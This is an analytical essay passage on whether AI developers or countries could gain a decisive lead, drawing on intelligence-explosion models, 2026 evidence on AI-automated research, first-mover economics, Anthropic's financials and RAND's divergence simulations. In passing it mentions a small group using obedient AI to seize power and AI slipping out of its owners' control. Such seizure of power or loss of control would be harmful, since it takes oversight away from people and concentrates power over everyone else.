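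Ord's paper gives reason to think the most extreme outcomes are less likely, but it is compatible with a wide range of less extreme ones. He thinks a plausible path begins with exponential growth at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over the work, each round of AI improvement takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until capability levels off. On this path, the ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's widens while the growth rate is rising, holds steady during the fast exponential phase, and falls to one after both level off, provided they face the same ceiling. Ord doubts that all intelligence explosions must end at the same level, and a leader with more or better hardware might level off higher.

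For years, people debated these questions in terms of "takeoff" speed. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days and moderate if it took months or years, and he thought it highly likely that one of the two would happen. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that change would be more gradual, with weaker AI transforming the economy before superhuman AI arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even gradual progress can yield a decisive lead. Ord considers a steady tenfold speed-up, which would make a six-month lead worth five years of ordinary progress. For a lead to become this large, progress only has to be fast compared with the time rivals take to catch up.

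### What the evidence of 2026 shows

AI now does a good deal of AI research. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By this definition, people still choose the problems and judge the results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that OpenAI's count of the workdays its agents perform measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

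Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes similar progress on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. The best systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly all of the time 15 months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than finding a new one, so the test shows only that AI can do a necessary part of research. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a research project with its researchers' decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.

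None of this measures how much faster AI is improving as a result. The closest figures are mostly people's estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's models made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. People judge such gains badly. A METR experiment in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but AI can easily write more lines than a task needs.

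Even a real gain in coding speed may speed up research only slightly, because the other steps still take time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes a fifth of a project's time, making everything else instantaneous would speed up the project at most fivefold.

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to test whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour and compute stopped growing. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and the research effort behind this gain, in researchers and chips, has also roughly tripled each year. A given percentage increase in effort has therefore produced roughly the same percentage gain in efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5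 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI still gave engineers almost no benefit. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

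The estimate could be too low or too high. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold. But the gain applies only to people's work. Salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and if people account for the same share of research effort, the fourfold gain raises total effort by only about 3% a point. Making both corrections gives 6%, still below the threshold. The threshold may also have risen. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that research effort is now growing much faster than the calculation assumes. Unless algorithms are also improving faster, each unit of effort is achieving less.

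On present evidence, AI is speeding up its own development, but the acceleration still depends on people and new chips. This conclusion rests on a survey of one company's staff and could be out of date within months. It also leaves open the possibility, raised by Cunningham and colleagues, that AI may first accelerate in work that a computer can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics, while advancing more slowly elsewhere. A developer could then gain a very large lead in software without a comparable lead in designing factories, for example.

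### Signs that a lead is widening

The best sign that a lead will grow would be that each improvement in the leading developer's models speeds up its research more than the last one did. Cunningham and colleagues propose experiments to measure how much extra research a better model produces, instead of asking staff to guess. They also ask companies to publish how much they spend on running AI researchers, which outsiders don't know. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times. If training a new model took six months one year and three the next, the leader would be approaching the conditions in which a lead grows.

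These measurements would not settle the matter, because Ord shows that no observation over a limited range can prove or rule out an explosion. Growth that is modest now may speed up later, and fast growth may stall. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop can also become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop. A year without visible acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that leads will stay small.

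The length of followers' lags is a separate measure. If the lags lengthen, followers are growing more slowly than the leader, perhaps because they lack chips or can no longer copy its findings. If the lags stay the same while progress accelerates, the leader is still pulling away, as in the table at the start. The recent lags of around half a year show no clear trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also contains mixed evidence, from ratings based on people's choices between two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another, so people preferred the top company's answer to the fourth company's only about 53% of the time. But the best closed model's advantage over open-weight models had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%. These percentages have no meaning on their own because the ratings' zero point is arbitrary, but the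 gap did grow.

Both signs become harder to interpret if the leader holds back its best systems, because the lead could appear to shrink while it was growing.

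## Who keeps the gains from a new AI system

The value of an invention is divided among its developer, the developer's suppliers and its customers. The commercial version of the first-mover claim is that the first company to build superhuman AI will keep most of the value it creates. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract worth $100 to a business. If the developer charges $30 and spends $5 of that on chips and electricity, the business gains $70, the developer keeps $25 and its suppliers receive $5. If a rival then offers an equally good contract for $10, the developer has to charge about $10 too, and the business gains about $90. How much a developer can charge therefore depends on how much better its system is than the next best one.

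### What inventors usually keep

The best-known estimate of the innovator's share comes from the economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Using data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that companies kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations as extra profit and passed the rest on through lower prices. Their share began at about 7% and shrank by roughly a fifth each year, while the benefits to everyone else continued.

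The 2.2% figure is an average across the whole economy, so a few inventors may have kept far more. Even a small share can be a lot of money, since 2.2% of $10 trillion is $220 billion. If superhuman AI followed the average, its developer could become the richest company in history while keeping only about 2% of the value the AI created.

Imitation is one reason the share is so low. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, cite Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate patented inventions for about 65% of the original cost, and did so within four years for 60% of the inventions. In a study of 46 major product innovations, the average wait for the first competitor fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. In AI, competitors have recently followed within months.

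### How first movers have fared

An earlier review, *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), identified three ways to gain by moving first. A company can stay ahead in technology, buy scarce assets before its rivals do, or win customers who would find it costly to switch. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. But followers benefit from the pioneer's research without paying for it, learn from its mistakes, and can adopt a newer technology while the pioneer is still committed to the old one.

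An AI developer can secure scarce chips and data centres by signing contracts years ahead. Network effects seem to be a weaker advantage, because a company that uses a model to write software gains little when other companies use the same model. Switching costs vary, since a programmer can often change models in minutes but a bank that has built its procedures around one model cannot.

It is hard to measure how often pioneers win, because failed pioneers drop out of the records and successful latecomers come to see themselves as pioneers. In one widely used database, 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, avoided this problem by reading books and magazines written when each product was new. In 36 product categories, from safety razors to video games, 47% of the first companies to sell the product had failed, meaning the original brand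 was no longer on sale. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting failures as zero, and only 11% of them still led their markets.

Companies that entered later did much better. Those that led when sales first took off had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years for products launched after the Second World War, and only 8% had failed. MITS pioneered personal computers in 1975. IBM entered six years later and was the market leader when Golder and Tellis wrote. They credit the early leaders' success to spending heavily on building the market.

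Their study measures market share and survival, so a pioneer that made excellent profits for ten years and then left the market counts as a failure. *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) measures profit instead, and finds that pioneers were ahead for about 12 to 14 years before higher costs put them behind. In AI, a profit lead that long would be very valuable.

The results also depend on what counts as a new product. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a follower in copying machines, although it was the first to sell a machine that copied onto plain paper. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, found that pioneers in industrial goods survived better than early followers when the product improved on an existing one, but no better when the product was really new. Superhuman AI could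 belong in either group, because developers would probably reach it through a series of better models, but its uses might have no precedent.

Fast technical change tends to hurt pioneers. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a study of European mobile phone companies, in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Samsung, by contrast, entered successive generations of memory chips first, earned high profits before rivals arrived, and spent those profits on reaching the next generation first. A leading AI company would have to do the same to keep its lead, with much less time between generations.

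Lieberman himself now thinks that first movers on balance "don't do well", though being first helps in some circumstances.

### Prices, revenue and suppliers in 2026

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast, and users have received most of the gain. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index looked at the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of more than 99%.

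Prices are still falling at the top of the market. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that a task costs about 40% less with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because the newer model has a lower price and is more efficient. Anthropic says it preserved its margins, so customers received savings that the company could have tried to keep.

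Even so, Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly, from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion. These figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, and press reports of its recent revenue rely largely on unnamed sources.

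Running its models for customers cost Anthropic about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 88% a year earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), which relies on reporting by The Information rather than published accounts, puts the company's gross margin for 2024 at minus 94%, meaning that it spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar it earned.

A margin of 85% suggests that competition has not yet driven prices down to cost. Customers may be willing to pay a lot for the best model on tasks where cheaper ones fail. Or Anthropic may have more demand than its chips can serve, which would give it little reason to cut prices. If the chip shortage is the main cause, the margin could shrink once new data centres open.

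The margin also leaves out the cost of building the next model. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research, training and its own use of Claude. That was 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It was slightly more than half of Anthropic's operating costs. The company therefore made an operating loss of $693 million over the six months, although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that it made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter.

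Suppliers are in a strong position because developers must commit to buying capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic has agreements for chips, computing power and data centres worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times count cited by the Indian Express. Some of these are conditional, but many require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. If a rival took Anthropic's customers, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers much of this money.

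Amazon and Google profit from Anthropic by selling it computing power, taking a fee for reselling Claude and owning shares in the company, while also competing with it. So some of the profit that the developer nominally keeps belongs to its suppliers through their shares.

The ranking of the developers has changed too. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025), OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25%, while Anthropic's reached 32%. The article gives no source for these shares, so they are only a rough guide. OpenAI kept a very large consumer business, with more than 2.5 billion prompts a day. The advantage from its early start with ChatGPT has therefore lasted better among consumers than among companies.

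None of these figures measures the developers' share of the total value, because nobody knows how much AI is worth to its users beyond what they pay.

### A worked example

Suppose a new AI product is worth 20 a year to its users for five years, or 100 in total, and is then obsolete. Chips and electricity cost 2 a year, whoever sells the product. While the developer is the only seller, it charges 12 a year, because too many customers would refuse a higher price. When a rival arrives with an equally good product, competition cuts the total that users pay to 4 a year, and the two companies split the sales equally. All users keep using the product throughout, nobody discounts future income, and the cost of inventing the product is left aside for now.

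The developer therefore earns 10 a year after running costs until a rival arrives, and 1 a year afterwards. With a four-month lead, it earns 3.3 before the rival arrives and 4.7 in the remaining 56 months, or 8 in all. With a two-year lead, it earns 20 before the rival arrives and 3 afterwards, or 23 in all.

| When the rival arrives | Developer | Rival | Suppliers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
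| After four months | 8 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
| After two years | 23 | 3 | 10 | 64 |
| Never | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Lengthening the lead sixfold almost triples the developer's share, but users still get most of the value. The developer's share also depends on how long the product stays useful. If users got the full value of 100 in one year instead of five, with prices and costs in the same proportion to value, a four-month lead would cover a third of the product's life and the developer would keep 20.

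Whether a rival enters also depends on the cost of copying. If the product cost 10 to invent, a developer with a four-month lead would lose 2 overall. If copying cost 65% as much as inventing, as in Mansfield's research, the rival would spend 6.5 to earn about 5, so it would lose money too. A rival that foresaw this might stay out and leave the developer with the whole market. Entry is more likely if there are cheap ways to imitate the product, such as training on the leader's answers, or if investors or governments will accept losses now in the hope of leading later.

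### What superhuman AI could change

A developer could keep a superhuman system for its own use and apply it to research, investment or new inventions. This would also make the system harder to copy. Anthropic already uses at least two-thirds of its compute for purposes other than serving customers, but sales pay for nearly all of that. A developer that stopped selling its best system would have to fund itself from older products, investors' money or whatever the system could earn by other means. The longer it kept the system off the market, the more likely a rival would be to start selling something similar.

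The developer could also enter other industries itself. For example, it could design drugs and collect the profit on them instead of charging a drug company for help with research. But it would still need clinical trials, factories and regulators' approval, and companies that already have laboratories and sales networks could demand a large share of the profit for their help. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a similar problem in chipmaking, where companies that pioneered new machines for printing circuits failed when the materials they needed from other companies were not ready.

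Customers might also avoid a supplier that competes with them if another developer's system is nearly as good. But companies sometimes do buy from competitors, as Anthropic does from Amazon and Google. A superhuman system might learn to run factories and trials better than established companies. The developer would then earn much more, although imitators would follow it into each industry.

The commercial claim is most plausible if the leader improves its system faster than others can copy it. In the example, the rival would then only ever sell an older version. But users will pay extra only for the difference between the two. Suppose the new version is worth 20 a year to them and the older one 15, and the rival sells the older one at its running cost of 2. Users would gain 13 a year from the older version, so the developer can charge at most 7 for the new one. After running costs, the developer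 keeps 25 over the five years, even though nobody ever catches up. It would keep only 10 if the older version were worth 18 a year, and the full 50 if the older version could not do the job at all.

A permanent lead is worth most in work where only the best system succeeds, such as finding a drug that nobody else can find. It is worth much less in routine office work, which an older system may do well enough. A lead of only a few months limits the gains further, because most businesses need longer than that to change how they work. The developer would then have to turn its lead into something that lasts longer, such as patents, long contracts or control of scarce chips.

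## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country can gain more from AI than its leading developer does, because its other businesses and its consumers also benefit from using it. If AI made one country's economy grow much faster than all the others for long enough, that country could produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the work on a software intelligence explosion, considers this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls his conclusions tentative and doesn't address whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

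### Growing faster by being larger

Davidson expects economic growth to become faster than exponential once AI and robots can do nearly all work, including physical work. An economy could then spend its output on building more artificial workers, which would produce more output, so its growth rate would keep rising. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so the larger of two separate economies also grows faster.

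Suppose the world consists of two blocs that neither trade with nor copy each other, one with 60% of output and the other with 40%. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller bloc has grown only two and a half times, and the larger bloc's share is about 86%. That share passes 99% once the larger bloc has grown roughly 200-fold. The smaller bloc's economy has nearly tripled by then, so a country's share of world output can become insignificant while its people get richer.

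This requires output to double every couple of years or faster. Davidson finds it plausible that machines could eventually double their numbers in weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) reports an estimate by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti that output will be only 4% higher by 2040, and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. They argue that production depends on its "weak links", the tasks still hard to automate. They base their model on the effects of automation in the United States over the past 70 years.

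Epoch AI found the opposite in its simulations. Even after it added uncertain investors, workers who cannot change jobs and too little research spending, growth still became explosive around the point where AI could do all economically valuable tasks. Jones and Tonetti's hard tasks delay full automation, while Epoch AI describes what happens near it, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. Davidson's argument concerns a world with hardly any weak links left.

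### Trade, imitation and factories abroad

Countries that trade with one another share their growth, so whether a country can outgrow the rest depends on the size of its trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could keep trading among themselves and, with three quarters of world output, outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

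Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past that point, citing the Industrial Revolution, when Britain's share of world output grew eightfold. If the ratio of American to foreign output rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73%. The comparison is loose, since Britain must have started with less than an eighth of world output, and a small share has more room to multiply. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, but they would have to act as one bloc.

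No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chip production is spread across many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, or in about 11 days if it doubled every week. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead. But this argument depends on the leader already growing extremely fast and on the damage being equal. A leader that lost access to the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing chips might suffer more than its rivals.

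Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries could imitate the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies that others had already developed. Followers could similarly learn from a leader's AI by training on its answers or by taking apart the robots and chips the leader sells. The leader's government could forbid such sales, but that would stop its own companies from earning money abroad.

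The location of factories makes imitation even harder to prevent. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and AI is worth most when it can direct them. In Davidson's example, American AI systems teach German workers to build advanced robots with existing German machines, and those robots then build the next generation in Germany. For this reason, Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

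American companies might still collect most of the profit. A single AI company could charge German manufacturers a monopoly price, whereas several competing companies would probably leave the manufacturers with most of the gain. Davidson also wonders whether American companies could gradually buy the world's factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy new technology. But owning a factory gives less control than having it on your territory, because the host government can tax or confiscate it.

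Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies together extend today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had used obedient AI to seize power might also make the effort. Otherwise, he expects competition between American companies to spread the technology.

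Members of such a bloc would have a reason to hesitate, because if countries with 51% of world output can leave the other 49% behind, a majority within the bloc can later do the same to its partners. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the members together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government can stop regions from breaking away.

He also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of physical capital. Starting with $1 trillion, the company could exceed that in nine months if its machines doubled every month. Davidson estimates that just after AGI they would double in about a year, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later judged faster doubling more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first.

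### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest could have far more energy than all others combined. Davidson does not claim that the leading country could capture all of it. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries anticipated the expansion and built their own spacecraft. Its share of the world economy would then stay the same.

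Space could matter more by making a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once it runs out of new technologies to discover, the others can catch up technologically. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, it keeps its advantage even after they do. This argument depends on the leader first outgrowing the others by some other means.

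### RAND's model of two blocs

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) works out when an economic lead would widen by itself. A leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead reinforces itself so that the follower cannot catch up in time, whatever it does. Sytsma stresses that this is an advantage in resources, which does not by itself enable the leader to coerce anyone.

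He models two blocs and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap is how much more capacity it has to run AI. He measures each gap on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader is ahead by a factor of two, and 4.6 means it is ahead by a factor of a hundred.

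The leader begins with a temporary head start in all three. After that, each gap affects the others. Better technology leads to wider use, and wider use produces experience and data that improve the technology. Both raise the leader's income, and it spends some of the extra income on hardware. If x, z, h and y are the gaps in technology, deployment, hardware and income, the equations after the head start are

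dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

dh/dt = μ·y + λh·h

When the leader has too little hardware to use AI as widely as it wants, an extra term reduces deployment, and the technology improves only through the use that the hardware allows. h then replaces z in the first equation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations | Value in the "stable gap" scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
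| λz | How the deployment gap changes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
| λh | How the hardware gap changes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
| β | How much wider use improves technology | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 |

A negative λ means a gap closes by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader. At −0.15, the gap halves in less than five years. A positive λx means the technology gap widens by itself, as in an intelligence explosion.

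### The two tests for divergence

If hardware is plentiful and the technology gap tends to close by itself, the blocs diverge when βρ > λxλz. Here βρ is the strength of the loop between technology and use, and λxλz is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. "Stable gap" is one of several illustrative scenarios that Sytsma uses. Its values give βρ = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and λxλz = 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the blocs diverge.

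A deployment gap of 1 can sustain a technology gap of 0.2 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.3. That technology gap can in turn sustain a deployment gap of 1.3 × 0.4 ÷ 0.15, or about 3.6. Because this is larger than the initial deployment gap, both gaps keep growing. With these parameter values, they eventually double about every five years on the logarithmic scale.

If hardware is scarce, the leader has to earn money and buy more of it before it can use AI more widely. If investment responds quickly to higher income, the blocs then diverge when βμ > λx(λh + μ). The test is more complicated if investment responds slowly. In the same scenario, βμ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and the right side is −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015, so the blocs converge, whereas the lead would have grown without the hardware shortage.

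The gap shrinks very slowly, however. Its most persistent part takes about 32 years to halve, so the scenario looks almost stable over 20 years. The blocs would diverge if μ were only a little higher, at 0.065 instead of 0.05. Sytsma scaled μ to correspond roughly to the share of national income that a bloc invests in AI infrastructure each year, so this would mean raising that share from about 5% to 6.5%. A chip shortage can therefore protect the follower, but it can also hold the follower back while the leader advances, if the leader invests enough of its income in overcoming the shortage.

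### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, each time drawing the parameters at random from their ranges. He varied the length of the head start and whether investment in general responded quickly or slowly to higher productivity. Incomes converged in 20% to 24% of the runs, whatever the head start. They diverged in the rest, and in many of those runs the gap reached a hundredfold.

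| Head start | Hundredfold gap within 20 years, slow capital | Hundredfold gap within 20 years, fast capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 46% |
| 6 months | 45% | 53% |
| 12 months | 46% | 57% |
| 24 months | 58% | 62% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, but it hardly affected whether the blocs converged, because that depends on how the gaps feed back on each other. In the diverging runs that did not reach a hundredfold gap, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years.

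The runs that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to do so, and 96% of them included an intelligence explosion. In 80 of the 82 that did not, the leader reached the gap mainly by investing its income in hardware. In the other two, it relied only on the loop between technology and use.

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap if it waited until the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies, which slows the leader's research and hardware construction. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The delays in the table are averages for the runs that still reached a hundredfold gap.

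| Cause of divergence | Follower's policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Denial | Weak | 3% | 0.4 years |
| | | Medium | 6% | 0.9 years |
| | | Strong | 12% | 1.3 years |
| | Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 0.0 years |
| | | Medium | 0.6% | 0.0 years |
| | | Strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years |
| No explosion | Denial | Weak | 30% | 2.6 years |
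| | | Medium | 68% | 4.9 years |
| | | Strong | 93% | 6.9 years |
| | Containment | Weak | 10% | 0.4 years |
| | | Medium | 15% | 0.8 years |
| | | Strong | 19% | 1.3 years |

Late action works well only when there is no explosion, and those figures come from only a little over 80 runs. Even strong early denial prevented only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involved an explosion. In the model, a follower with a fifth of the leader's income can also still restrict the leader's supplies, which is realistic only if the follower controls something the leader cannot replace, such as critical minerals.

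### What the percentages depend on

These percentages are the shares of runs that diverge, not the chances that a country will gain a decisive economic advantage. Sytsma drew each parameter evenly from a wide range because nobody knows the true values, and he presents the results as what could happen under different assumptions. The percentages therefore depend largely on the ranges he chose.

The range for λx matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of it is positive, which assumes that progress reinforces itself. Within the other ranges Sytsma chose, nothing can offset a positive λx, so every run with one diverged. These runs make up most of the roughly 80% that diverged. Among the runs without a positive λx, more than half converged.

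Hundredfold gaps are even more concentrated in the runs with self-reinforcing progress. If the draws were even, about 2,500 runs had such progress, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs did, or about 5%. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress a 10% chance would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, instead of the 39% to 62% in the table. That figure isn't a forecast either, because it still depends on all the other ranges.

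Sytsma based the upper limit for λx on Eth and Davidson's estimate of how much automated research could speed up software. He guessed that half of software progress matters for technology as a whole, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed lasts after the follower has copied what it can. He also notes that if followers catch up faster when they are further behind, fewer cases would diverge and the gap would level off, though possibly at a very high level.

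A hundredfold gap is extreme even by the standards of people who expect AI to transform the economy. To open one in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Growth settles at about 18% a year in one of the best-known models of full automation, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. At that rate, the leader would be only 27 times ahead after 20 years, even if the follower did not grow at all.

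The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma shows that a decisive advantage remains possible without this assumption, although dropping it would affect how soon the gap opened. Two other assumptions are harder to relax: that the blocs do not trade goods with each other, which removes Davidson's first objection, and that the AI stays under its owners' control. If the owners lost control, the leader might not be able to use its larger economy.

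### Smaller gaps and longer delays

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, considers the related question of whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence. The first was the period in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. According to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), the paper's main subject is the growing divide between wealthy countries that can afford to invest in AI and developing countries that may fall behind.

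The Council mostly leaves AGI out of its analysis. It collects estimates of how much output could rise with more limited AI, from about 1% over ten years (the economist Daron Acemoglu) to between 20% and 45% (Aldasoro and colleagues). If the United States achieved the highest estimate and no other country gained anything, the American share of world output would rise from 25% to about 33%, still far short of the half that Davidson's argument requires.

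The Council's table also includes a 2001 estimate by Robin Hanson that output could grow by 45% a year if machines did all human work. If the United States grew at that rate and every other country grew at 2%, the American share of world output would pass 99% in about 16 years. So the claim that one country could outgrow the rest of the world depends almost entirely on assuming full automation, and ordinary forecasts of AI's economic benefits give it little support.

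Some of the Council's other evidence is weaker. It reports that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown by an average of 2.5% a year since ChatGPT's release, compared with 1.1% for the G7 group of rich countries. The comparison does not show that AI caused the difference, since the two groups differ in many other ways.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, models how AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries even if all of them eventually get the same benefit. It assumes that automation raises growth in the leading economies from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, and that poor countries get the same boost ten years later. By year 25, a poor country's income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. After that, the gap stops widening but does not close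 in the model.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) attributes the delay partly to wages. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, Malawi, a worker costs $2,000, so the same robot loses money until it becomes much cheaper. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity. The ten-year figure is based on past technologies, such as the internet, which reached poor countries about six years after rich ones and then spread less widely there.

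The gap at the end of the delay is e^(extra growth × delay). With 16 percentage points of extra growth and a ten-year delay, this is e^1.6, or about fivefold. If machines took over only half of the work that people still do, growth would reach 7.7% and the gap would be about 1.8-fold. Latham-Proença counts China among the leading economies, so he does not model its rivalry with the United States. But with 16 points of extra growth and a six-month delay, about the present lag in AI models, the formula gives a gap of only 8%. At that growth rate, a hundredfold gap would take a 29-year delay.

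A short lag in AI therefore produces a large economic gap only if growth keeps accelerating, as in Davidson's argument, or if the follower takes much longer to put AI to use than to build it.

### Inventing AI and using it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the use of a technology has mattered more than its invention. The central claim of his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, as summarised in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), is that countries rise by adopting general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, across many industries, and that dominating a few new industries is not enough. Wellisz recalls that American officials in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors, but Japan never did.

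According to the University of Oxford, Ding's theory emphasises the institutions that spread a technology through the whole economy. In an interview published by Lawfare, he argued that China is much worse at spreading technology than most people think. If he is right, China could match American AI models and still gain less from AI than the United States does. But the United States has no obvious lead in adoption. It ranks low for the use of generative AI, although that ranking is weak evidence of how far AI has changed factories and offices.

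Sytsma's model can show what happens when one bloc leads in technology and another in use, although he always starts with the same bloc ahead in both. With the "stable gap" values and plentiful hardware, the bloc behind in technology eventually takes the lead in both if its advantage in use is more than about 1.4 times its disadvantage in technology, because wider use gives it more experience, which improves its AI. With a smaller advantage in use, the bloc with better technology wins.

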